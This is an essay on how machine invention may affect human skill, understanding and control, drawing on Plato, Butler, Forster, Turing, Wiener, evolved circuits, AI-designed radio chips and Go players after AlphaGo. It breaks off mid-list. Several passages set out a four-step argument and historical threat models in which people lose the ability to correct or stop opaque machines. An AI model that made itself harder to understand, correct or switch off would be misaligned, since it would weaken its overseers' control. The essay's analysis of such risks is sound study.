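# Effects of machine inventiveness on human creativity, self-image and dependence on machines that no one can understand

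## The worry in four steps, and where it comes from

People have handed physical work and calculation to machines for centuries, and more recently they have begun to hand over invention. This raises an old worry that people who let machines invent for them will lose the ability to invent, come to rely on results that nobody can understand, and eventually be unable to correct or stop the machines. Philosophers, novelists and mathematicians have each contributed part of this worry, the earliest about 2,400 years ago. Together, these parts form an argument with four premises.

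1. Delegation of invention: people let machines find new ideas, designs and proofs, while they themselves set the goals and judge the results.
2. Weakening of skill and self-image: people who stop inventing get worse at it, or never learn it, and no longer see it as something they are good at and valued for.
3. Reliance on results no one follows: people go on using what the machines produce although nobody can explain why it works or why it is true.
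4. Loss of control: people can no longer correct, redirect or stop the machines at a cost they would accept.

Each step follows from the one before it only with an added assumption. Delegation weakens skill only if the skill depends on practice and people don't replace the delegated work with something equally demanding. An architect who leaves the load calculations to a program may spend the saved hours on design and become a better architect. The loss of skill can also take two forms. Deskilling is the decline of an ability that a person already had. Failure to acquire skill means never learning it, because a machine did the work through which people normally learn. A study that follows experienced workers for a year can detect only deskilling. The step about self-image assumes that people value themselves for outperforming machines. Many do not. People still run, for example, even though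 cars are faster.

Weak skills lead people to rely on unexplained results only if they can't explain the results because they lack the skill, and if they accept results without an explanation. They often have a decent reason to accept them, because people can verify that a result is correct without understanding why it holds well enough to explain it, vary it and apply it elsewhere. When a computer has checked a proof line by line, people can be certain of the result and still not know why it holds. For example, the mathematician Georges Gonthier completed a machine-checked proof in 2005 of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The proof goes through hundreds of separate cases.

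The widest gap in the argument is between unexplained results and loss of control, because people can switch off a machine without knowing how it works. The argument must also claim either that people who don't understand a machine fail to notice trouble in time, or that they would now lose too much by stopping it. Different authors supplied these two claims.

### The texts behind the steps

The premise about skill is the oldest. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth, who offers King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus predicts that writing "will create forgetfulness in the learners' souls", because they will trust marks on a page and stop exercising their memories, and that it will give them "the show of wisdom without the reality". Since Thamus is talking about learners, he is describing a failure to acquire skill, along with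 an inflated self-image. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back, so someone who has only the text has a result but cannot get it explained. He does accept that writing is useful for storing reminders for old age. The passage does not discuss invention or control.

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, added control to the worry in June 1863 with a letter to The Press of Christchurch, *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name Cellarius. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life that evolves with human help. He predicts that the "self-regulating, self-acting power" people keep adding will do for machines what intellect has done for people, until people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thinks people may well be comfortable under this arrangement. Yet he ends by proposing that every machine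 be destroyed at once, and says that if people find this impossible, it proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

This test for servitude is too broad. Nobody could abolish farming either, yet farmers change their crops. People can often correct something they cannot do without, but Butler considers only whether they can do without it. His letter is also partly a joke (in it he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and he did not stick to one view of the matter. In the preface to his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, he mentions a second newspaper article that approached machines from another side and became the basis for the discussion in the book. The people of his imaginary country have followed the letter's advice and destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, a figure they reached after long wrangling over whether to spare a kind of mangle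 that washerwomen liked. The joke has a point, since how much people would lose by giving up machines depends heavily on where they draw the line.

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) comes closest to making the whole argument. Its characters live alone in underground cells, where a worldwide Machine feeds them, carries their conversations and produces their poetry. They pride themselves on having ideas, yet a celebrated lecturer tells them "Beware of first-hand ideas!" and recommends tenth-hand ones. When a young man named Kuno reaches the surface, his mother is shocked that he found his own way there. The Machine's builders, long dead, left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only a portion and nobody understands the whole. Then small things go wrong. Gasping sounds interrupt the music, the bath water stinks, and the poems stop rhyming properly. People complain to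 the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, wait, and get used to the faults. By the time the beds fail to appear, the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Soon afterwards everything stops and the people die.

In Forster's story, people lose control of the Machine without any rebellion on its part, because nobody can maintain it and everyone has adjusted to the warnings instead of acting on them. The convicted bomber Theodore Kaczynski and the computer scientist Bill Joy later described this drift into dependence in nonfiction. Forster's story contains little machine invention, but Isaac Asimov wrote about an inventive robot in "Light Verse" (1973), which an essay on machine creativity from the Ethics and Public Policy Center in Washington retells (EPPC, 2005). A hostess is famous for light-sculptures that her robot secretly makes because of a fault that nobody can reproduce. A guest who wants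 to help repairs the robot, which permanently ends its ability to make the sculptures, and she kills him.

The mathematician Alan Turing took the idea of machine control directly from Butler. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme, Turing (1951) guessed that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He did not explain how this would happen. Until then, he thought, intellectuals would fear for their jobs but would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were trying to say. On that view, the work of following machine results keeps human intelligence in training, which is the opposite of the second premise.

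Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), explained how a machine could do things its programmer did not foresee. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the assumption that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence is a checkers program from IBM. A simple game-playing program scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and mobility, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning program also reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and uses those weights from then on. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the person who had programmed it, with tactics that may be quite unforeseen.

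That same year, Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the program, replied in *Science* that nothing had come out of it that had not gone in. This contradicts Wiener less than it seems to. The weights did follow from Samuel's rules and the games played, but Samuel could not have predicted them, and Wiener's argument depends only on that unpredictability.

Wiener next argues that even if people can in principle come to understand any machine they build, they may do so long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. An off switch does not solve this, because people who get no usable information from a fast machine do not know when to turn it off. Wiener compares the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he gets no signals from them about his position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may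 go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's version of the argument goes from delegation to loss of control without any loss of skill. Samuel, for example, had not got worse at checkers. Wiener therefore doesn't need the second premise, which gets most of the attention in newspapers, and evidence that people are keeping their skills would not refute him.

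In a passage from *God & Golem, Inc.* that The Marginalian (2019) reprints, Wiener denies that the future will be "a comfortable hammock" and expects help from machines to come "at the cost of supreme demands upon our honesty and our intelligence". Whether people could meet such demands depends on how a society treats its thinkers. Erik Larson's chapter *The End of Science?* quotes a manuscript on invention from the early 1950s in which Wiener held that new ideas arise where there are many well-trained intellects, "and above all where intellect is valued". This links self-image to skill, because a society that thinks less of human minds will train fewer of them. Wiener was complaining about large corporate and military research programmes, though, and it was Larson who extended the point to machines that invent.

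### New to its maker, or new in history

Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Whether that is true of later machines depends on what "originate" means. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), treats creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, and distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is psychologically creative if it is new to the mind that produces it, and historically creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. A child who notices unaided that 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 adds up to a square number, and that the pattern continues, has had a psychologically creative idea. When the first person noticed it, the idea was historically creative as well.

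An EPPC essay describes a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to generate mathematical concepts. It seemed to arrive at several well-known theorems, but by his own account it found no "new-to-mankind" mathematics. Thirty years later, the essay reported that no program had yet produced an important new theorem. The mathematician David Mumford, a judge for a prize offered for the first one, did not at that time expect a winner within a hundred years.

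The premises concern different kinds of novelty. The premise about delegating invention concerns things that are new in history, such as drugs, circuits and theorems. The premise about skill mainly concerns what is new to the learner, since people learn to invent by finding out things that others found out long ago. A machine can therefore harm students' learning without ever having discovered anything, by supplying answers they would otherwise have had to work for. Real discoveries by a machine in a laboratory, however, may not harm anyone's training. Public debate often treats evidence that machines can invent as evidence that they weaken human skill, or the reverse, but each claim needs its own evidence.

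### Dependence and opacity

Relying on something one cannot examine is not in itself a sign of decline. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that if a person has good reason to think an expert has good reasons for a claim, the person has good reason to believe it, even without the expert's evidence or the training to assess it. One of his examples is the belief that a car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding, which most drivers hold on a mechanic's word. Another is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or vouched for all of the work. He concluded that it is sometimes irrational to insist on thinking for oneself. In both examples, people ultimately depend on others who have the evidence, such as the mechanic who has looked at the carburettor.

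Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, described cases where there may be nobody who understands the process. He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know, at that time, all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. It is essentially opaque if she could not know them all, given the kind of being she is. A rain forecast on a phone is an everyday example. A computer produces it by repeatedly solving equations for the air in a huge number of small cells, and no meteorologist could go through all the arithmetic.

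Meteorologists trust the forecast anyway, and they are right to, because forecasts have matched the weather well for decades. Their trust now rests on that record of success rather than on someone's evidence. But a record only supports trust in cases like the ones it covers. Tomorrow's rain is much like last week's, while an invention is to some degree unlike anything before it, so a record is least reassuring for the inventions this argument is about.

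Processes can be opaque too, and an opaque process can have a clear result. A program may search a billion candidate designs in a way nobody could retrace and find one that any engineer understands immediately. The worry arises only when people cannot follow the result either.

### Three meanings of "no one can understand it"

The phrase "no one can understand" can mean that no one understands a result yet, though people could explain it if they did the work. The argument then has to assume that people will come to depend on such results faster than they explain them, and that this will happen where delay is dangerous. Wiener's case is of this kind. Loss of skill also does the most harm here, because only skilled people can explain the results. If there are fewer such people, some results may never be explained, even if they are no harder to understand than before.

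It can also mean that no single person understands the thing, though a group does. This is true of large modern machines and of Hardwig's physics paper. It is alarming only if we also assume that the group will stop functioning, because its members no longer train successors or can no longer combine what they know. Forster's story depends on that assumption. His engineers have a complete set of directions between them, and the Machine still stops. The remedies are ordinary ones, such as documentation, apprenticeships and practice at repairs. Machine inventiveness makes them harder to carry out only if it removes the people who would do the documenting.

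The strongest meaning is that no human could ever understand the result, which is a case of essential opacity. The argument then no longer needs the premise about skill, since even the most able and best-trained generation could not understand the result. It needs a premise about checking instead, that people will rely on such results where tests and proofs cannot substitute for understanding. If tests can substitute for it, people are in the meteorologist's position and may be quite safe. Wiener was prepared to grant that people may be unable to build any machine whose behaviour they could not comprehend "sooner or later".

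A researcher who has failed for five years to see why something works cannot tell from that failure whether someone will eventually explain it or nobody ever will. Confident claims that a machine's output is beyond human understanding therefore deserve some suspicion, as do confident promises that an explanation is coming.

### The objection from past false alarms

Critics of the whole argument usually point to earlier warnings like it. In Plato's account, Thamus expected writing to ruin the mind. Butler saw servitude in the steam engine. In the mid-1940s, according to *Mocking AI Panic*, newspapers warned that the room-sized computer, "the controlled monster", could soon become "the monster in control" and reduce people to "degenerate serfs". This did not happen. Critics argue that if people have raised the same alarm about one tool after another and been wrong each time, they are probably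 wrong again.

This fair argument should lower anyone's confidence, but it counts some cases too generously. Thamus made a prediction about memory and a judgment about wisdom. The prediction may well have been correct, since few literate adults today could recite a long epic by heart. His judgment that the loss would leave people worse off was wrong, because people gained far more from writing than they lost. So the record supports "people lost an ability and gained by the exchange" at least as well as "people lost nothing", and the difference matters to anyone studying skill. The record also provides little evidence about an irreversible loss of control, which by its nature would happen only once.

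Defenders of the worry can reply more directly that earlier tools did not invent. Writing stored what people had thought, and calculators carried out steps that people had laid down. People could then spend the effort they saved on coming up with ideas. A machine that comes up with ideas takes over the work that people used to turn to. If that is right, past alarms were about a different kind of tool, and the fact that they proved wrong is weak evidence about inventive machines.

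The reply depends on the old dispute about originality. If Lovelace and Samuel were right that machines only return what people put in, then the new tools are like the old ones and the record of the old ones fully applies. If they were wrong, that record is no longer a reason for calm, but each of the four steps in the worry would still need its own evidence. There are also some thirty years of experience with delegated invention to examine, since engineers were already getting designs from computers in the 1990s that they could not explain.

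## Evolved circuits: early inventions that their makers could not explain

In the 1990s, a few engineers began using computers to evolve circuits instead of designing them themselves. A person decided what the circuit should do and how to score each attempt, and a program found the design. Some of the resulting circuits worked well, but the engineers could not understand how. These circuits are an early test of whether people who delegate invention to machines come to rely on results that no one understands.

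### How a program breeds a design

In the 1960s, John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms, which improve a list of numbers, such as the settings of a gas pipeline, by imitating natural selection. In 1987, his former student John Koza had the idea of breeding whole programs and structures in the same way, which became known as genetic programming.

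Suppose someone wants a formula that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 6 and 3 into 12. The program may build it from x, whole numbers, and the signs for adding, subtracting and multiplying.

1. Random candidates: the program strings together formulas at random, say x + 3, x × x, x + x and 5 − x.
2. A score: it tries 1, 2 and 3 in each formula and adds up how far the answers are from 2, 6 and 12. The formula x × x gives 1, 4 and 9, so its total error is 6. The errors of the others are 9 for x + 3, 8 for x + x and 15 for 5 − x.
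3. Selection: it discards 5 − x and uses the formulas with the smallest errors most often as parents.
4. Recombination: it swaps a part of one parent for a part of another. If x × x takes the place of the second x in x + x, the result is x + (x × x), which gives 2, 6 and 12 exactly. The other child of this swap is plain x, with an error of 14.
5. Mutation: it changes a single formula at random. If x × x becomes x × 3, the error falls from 6 to 4.
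6. Repetition: the new formulas replace the old ones, and the program starts again from the scoring until a formula is good enough.

The program found the answer, a number plus its own square, without algebra, and anyone can read the result. Real runs may use tens of thousands of candidates and hundreds of generations, and the parts may be transistors or lenses. A design earns a high score for working but nothing extra for being easy to follow, so there is no particular reason to expect people to understand it easily.

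### Koza's invention machine

Koza made his money selling instant-win lottery games to American states, then took a position at Stanford. According to a 2006 Popular Science profile, his breakthrough came in October 1995, when his computer assembled a working circuit from unconnected resistors, capacitors and other parts. A colleague recognised it as a low-pass filter, which lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones, and someone already held a patent on it.

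This gave Koza a way to measure inventiveness. Examiners grant patents only for steps that are not obvious to a skilled person, so a program that arrives unaided at a patented design has done something an examiner once judged inventive. By the end of 2003, he had listed 21 reinvented patents, the oldest from 1917. Eleven of the evolved designs infringed the original patents, and ten did the same job in another way. Koza's *Human-competitive machine invention by means of genetic programming* (2008) put the count at 28.

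One run produced an eyepiece for telescopes and binoculars. The program generated 75,000 random designs specifying the curvature, thickness and glass of the lenses, and an optical simulator scored the view through each. None was usable. After 295 generations, the program had an eyepiece with a 65-degree field of view, 10 degrees wider than that of the patented one Koza's team wanted to get around.

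On 25 January 2005, the US patent office granted a patent on a new invention by Koza's program, a set of improved controllers. Controllers are devices that, for example, hold a furnace at a set temperature. Popular Science called the patent one of the first for a nonhuman designer and said that the examiner did not know a computer had produced the design. The application, however, names three human inventors, including Koza.

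Koza argued from these results that logic governs neither human invention nor natural evolution, although most computer scientists assume that a good way of solving problems must be logically sound. He reasoned that an idea someone can deduce from known facts by known methods is obvious and earns no patent, so an invention has to contain a step that logic does not justify. His example was negative feedback, which feeds part of an amplifier's output back into its input, reversed, to reduce distortion. Harold Black of AT&T thought of it in 1927, but it so contradicted what engineers believed that his American patent took more than nine years, and the British patent office treated the application like one for a perpetual motion machine. Koza's program was not constrained by those beliefs, and by his account it found negative feedback very easily.

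Koza may well be right about how people find inventions, but how an invention was found has little bearing on whether people can understand it afterwards. Students now learn Black's amplifier from textbooks, and ordinary circuit theory explains it. People can also understand the designs that infringed patents, since somebody had already described each of them in writing. In Boden's terms, these designs were new to the program but not new in history. Koza's record therefore mostly shows that people can delegate invention and still understand the result.

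### The forecast of 2001

Robert Matthews's *The ideas machine*, a 2001 New Scientist article largely about Koza's work, came with the announcement that "Human inventiveness has reached the end of the road" and that something far smarter was about to take over. Koza was more careful that year in MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents*, where he guessed that his program had already invented things nobody had thought of, "but we don't know it". An expert would have had to look through tens of thousands of surviving designs to find the valuable ones. Five years later, Koza was still hoping for an invention that would sell. Popular Science remarked that genetic programming could not work out what people needed, and that Koza would have to do that himself.

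Matthews's line was wrong as a forecast about evolutionary computing. Engineers adopted the method for problems where they could state the goal exactly and score an attempt with little effort, and people still chose the problems and recognised which answers were worth having. The best-known machine discoveries of the 2020s came mainly from neural networks, a different area of research.

In some narrow jobs, though, software took over work that had needed imagination. Discover described a Scottish whisky company where five full-time planners used to decide which of 7 million casks to move each week. With evolutionary software, one person could do it, and the casks moved with nearly twice the efficiency. Jordan Pollack, who evolved walking robots at Brandeis University, told the magazine that "Programs that create won't stop us from creating." The software didn't stop the whisky planners from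 planning, but the company no longer needed most of them to do it. A skill may start to disappear this way, although we can't tell from this example whether the remaining planner could still have done the job by hand.

### Thompson's tone detector

Koza's program scored its lenses in a simulator. About a decade earlier, Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex had scored circuits on a real chip, with much stranger results. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes his search for a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The tones were square waves, which alternate between a high and a low voltage, at 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second (1 and 10 kHz). The output was supposed to settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other.

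The chip was a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each of which could perform a simple logical operation on signals from its neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what those cells did and how they were connected. He allowed no clock and no components outside the chip, which made the task so hard that many people thought it was impossible. The difficulty was that a cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while a cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, at least 200,000 times as long.

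The program started with 50 random strings. It scored each string by loading it into the chip, playing five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measuring how far apart the average output voltages for the tones were. The best string went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from recombining and mutating the better ones. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because they scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and the score has to reward very small improvements.

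| Generation | Behaviour of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly copied the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, but still copied the 10 kHz tone |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
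| 4,100 | Correct, without spikes |

The run took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on another project. He wrote that halfway through, the waveforms would have looked "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital designers treat a cell as either on or off, and they follow rules that give every cell time to settle. The search was not bound by these rules, so it could use all the voltages and delays that they normally hide.

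Thompson then had a program freeze cells at a constant value to find out which mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when the program froze them, and in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

The circuit also depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly over a range of about ten degrees. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening, the output started to flicker for one of the tones. Its score fell by about 7% when he loaded it into a different region of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same type. Another 100 generations in the new region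 restored perfect performance there. To evolve circuits that tolerated such differences, Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, so that only a circuit that worked on all of them would do well.

Davidson's *Creatures from primordial silicone* describes Thompson demonstrating a circuit that could tell the spoken words "go" and "stop" apart. Davidson reported that Thompson did not know how it worked and that there was no designer to ask.

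### What the later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later studied how the tone detector worked. Their article, *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics*, has a subtitle about bizarre circuits that work, "but do we need to understand them?" Engineers usually explain a circuit by saying what each part does. An evolved circuit may not have parts with distinct functions, so Thompson and Layzell used methods closer to neuroscience, such as freezing pieces, probing signals and applying unusual inputs.

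The circuit has three groups of cells, labelled A, B and C. Whenever the input goes high, the feedback loops in A and B stop within 20 billionths of a second and don't start again until the input drops. C, which supplies the output, is also static during this time. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input drops, the output is correct for the length of the pulse that just ended, so the circuit had apparently measured the pulse while nothing was happening inside it.

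Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and tried to prove themselves wrong. They saw power consumption fall to its resting level during the pulse. They built a detector for very brief stray signals, and it found none. A computer simulation of the circuit could not do the task, and neither could a copy they built from separate chips.

Studying the first ancestor that responded to frequency helped Thompson and Layzell understand the circuit. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had been. In the final circuit, A briefly does something similar, and B and C turn the difference into a steady high or low output. The unconnected cells lie on or next to the path of the signals from A, where they seem to fine-tune critical delays. Thompson and Layzell could not find out why A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short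 one, but they guessed that charge slowly builds up or leaks away somewhere in the chip.

Nobody could explain the circuit when it appeared, but Thompson and Layzell later explained most of it. A circuit with feedback loops can work well for a long time and then suddenly change its behaviour, which a test lasting a few seconds would miss. Their partial explanation let them conclude that such a late failure was very unlikely, because the tone detector resets itself every time the input goes high.

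Some evolved circuits were harder to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes Layzell and another colleague, Jon Bird, who found it "difficult to clarify exactly how" some of their evolved oscillators worked.

### Radio chips designed by deep learning

The same problem has come back in the design of wireless chips. At very high radio frequencies, the shape of a piece of metal determines which signals get through it and how strongly. Engineers traditionally take a shape from a textbook and adjust its dimensions. Electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta's group instead starts from the desired behaviour and has a computer look for a shape. Sengupta said of the traditional approach, "You're sort of limited to the human imagination" (Princeton University, 2025).

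His group divides the available area into a grid of tiles, each either metal or empty, and the finished patterns look like QR codes. There are far too many possible patterns to test them all. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a similar method for an amplifier on a 15 by 15 grid, where the number of possible patterns has 68 digits. The designers trained a neural network on about 75,000 example circuits and variations of them, until it could predict the behaviour of a new pattern in under a millisecond. They then searched for a good pattern with Holland's method, the genetic algorithm, using the network's predictions to score each candidate.

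Sengupta's group published its work in Nature Communications in 2024. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* reports that a job that used to take weeks of skilled work now took hours. SciTechDaily quoted Sengupta as saying of the new structures, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He also warned that the program can produce faulty elements, which human designers have to correct.

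"Cannot" was probably too strong. Two years later, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) wrote in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* only that how these patterns work "has received little study". They point to *Deep-Learning-Based Pixelated Microwave Filter Design and Characterization using Electro-Optical Electric-Field Measurements* (2026), in which measurements inside a filter showed currents like those in coupled lines and stubs, which are standard textbook elements.

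Zhou and Sengupta had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, look for familiar elements in the patterns. They gave it each layout as text, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe the layout as an ordinary circuit. It got the main connections right in all 22 layouts, but it typically placed features of the response about 16% too low in frequency, and it correctly estimated the intended frequency for only three of the eight designs that had one.

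Next they gave the model seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change up to 12 tiles in each and use five simulations. All seven designs improved, and five met their specifications. In one, the model identified a large patch of metal connected only to ground and changed two tiles to connect it to the signal path instead. The model predicted that the signal loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and a simulation of the new pattern gave 0.46.

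A correct prediction about an untried change is decent evidence that the model had identified what the patch does. It's less clear how much its explanations contributed to the other repairs, because Zhou and Sengupta ran each case only once and did not compare the model with a simple trial-and-error search on the same budget. People are also now getting their explanation of one machine's design from another machine, but it comes as a conventional circuit diagram, which an engineer can check against a simulation of the original pattern.

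### Testing in place of understanding

These engineers used designs they couldn't explain because the designs passed tests. How strange the designs were depended partly on whether they were tested in simulation or on a physical chip. A simulator for radio parts contains only known physics, so a search that relies on it can't select for any other effect. Thompson's circuit could use any effect that occurred on his chip, including at least one that he and Layzell could not reproduce in simulation. This difference may partly explain why the newer designs are less fragile. Microwave parts that a computer has designed from the desired behaviour keep working well despite small variations in manufacturing, according to FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design*.

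People kept control of these circuits. Thompson could replace his at any moment by loading another 1,800 bits, and nobody depended on it. The circuits are also poor evidence about weakening skills, because the experts who delegated the work could still analyse it. They do show that the third step, the loss of understanding, can begin without the second, the weakening of skills. The tone detector baffled a highly skilled engineer because the search did not use the concepts engineers use to design circuits, and his skill later made most of it intelligible.

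Passing a test shows only that a device works under the conditions tested. Thompson's circuit worked flawlessly at the temperatures of the original run but was unreliable a few degrees outside them. He knew to try the light bulb and the open windows because he understood that, without a clock, the circuit's timing must depend on properties of the chip that change with heat. Someone who knew nothing about electronics could have repeated the original test many times without discovering that the circuit was sensitive to temperature.

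## Go players after AlphaGo

Researchers can measure skill at the board game Go move by move, using records of professional games from long before machines overtook people and from afterwards. Nobody measured whether the engineers who evolved circuits became better or worse at designing their own. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Each tries to enclose more of the board than the other, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. Go has far too many possible games for anyone to calculate them all, so strong players rely on judgment that takes years of practice to acquire.

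### The match in Seoul

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation. Lee had looked at games AlphaGo played five months earlier and thought it played no better than an amateur, according to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

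The most famous move was the 37th of the second game. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, further from the edge than players thought wise in such a position. It had learned partly from records of human games and could estimate how likely a person was to play any given move. It put the chance of a person playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, as Brinkmann and colleagues note in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, so it was not simply imitating the games it had learned from.

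In the fourth game, Lee found a surprising move of his own, the 78th, which wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, its position collapsed, and it resigned. Lee later attributed the win to luck, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*.

Programs soon pulled much further ahead. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares players by Elo rating, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each one's chance of winning. No human has passed 3,900. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without any human games, reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the best human in history could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it.

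### Better moves and newer ones

In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis in PNAS of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after it and after the move the program would have made. The less the player's chance fell short of the program's, the better the decision. For example, if the program's move would have given a 55% chance and the player's own move gave 52%, the player lost three percentage points. The comparison took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 per move. The researchers measured novelty by how early in a game a player departed from every earlier game in the records.

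According to Scientific American's summary of the results, the quality of players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years and began to improve after AlphaGo's victories in 2016 and 2017. Players also introduced new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good decisions on average than familiar ones, but afterwards they were associated with better decisions.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if machines weakened human skill, but the scores measure how closely players matched a machine's evaluations, so a professional who memorises the moves the machine rates highest scores well even if he doesn't understand them. Players may also have learned moves that appear in no earlier human game from a program rather than inventing them. And because the study compares the years before AlphaGo with the years after it, other changes around that time could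 have contributed to the result.

The timing of the improvement does suggest that the machines caused it. According to the essayist Henrik Karlsson, play began to improve about 18 months after the Seoul match, when Leela Zero, a program anyone could download, came out. AlphaGo had mostly shown players its moves, but with Leela Zero they could try out an idea and see which replies the program considered and how it rated them. *Measuring an adaptive change in human decision-making from AI* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier study of 1.3 million moves, likewise found that professionals learned once they could observe the AI's reasoning.

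Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, provided something like a control group. In another study by Shin's group, described in *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), these players did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Army life may hold a player back in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but together with the timing it makes the programs the most likely cause of the improvement.

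### Learning or memorising

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, examined 749,190 moves from the years around the release of a strong free program in early 2017. Move quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points higher. Younger players gained more than older ones, and players in countries with more exposure to AI gained more than those in countries with less, according to an early version of the paper. Younger players may learn faster, or they may have spent more hours with the programs.

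The gains were largest early in the game, and players' moves came to match the program's suggestions more closely. Choi and colleagues point out that good advice is most useful at this stage because uncertainty is highest. Openings are also the easiest part of the game to memorise, because the same positions recur, whereas nearly every later position is new. Play apparently improved beyond the opening too, so memorising probably explains only part of the gain.

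How much openings changed depends on the measure. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight moves of standard patterns in nearly 70,000 games and concluded that AI had advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. Beheim looked at only the first two moves, but in 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024. By his measure, the variety of openings was lowest in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately when the programs arrived. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, though players in the 1930s had experimented far more boldly without machines. Within a few years of 2018, the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo.

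Beheim also found that the main families of openings are still the ones people had settled on during the twentieth century. Programs that learned the game from scratch came to play many of the same ones. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, was therefore probably too harsh when he said, after losing 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go" (quoted in Gobet and Sala, *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*).

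The newest programs have changed chess less than Go. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players, at least up to 2021, when the data end.

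### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

A better test of understanding is whether people can apply a machine's idea in positions they have never seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) ran this test with four chess grandmasters in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches possible continuations and chooses one, and its neural network turns every position it examines into thousands of numbers. The researchers looked for ideas in those numbers in three stages.

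1. Finding candidates: they looked for a pattern that was stronger at every step of the line AlphaZero chose than in lines it rejected. If z⁺ stands for the network's numbers in the chosen line and z⁻ for those in a rejected one, they wanted a list of weights v such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ throughout. (For plans that prevent something, they reversed the sign.) Among all such lists, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which sets most weights to zero and keeps the pattern simple.
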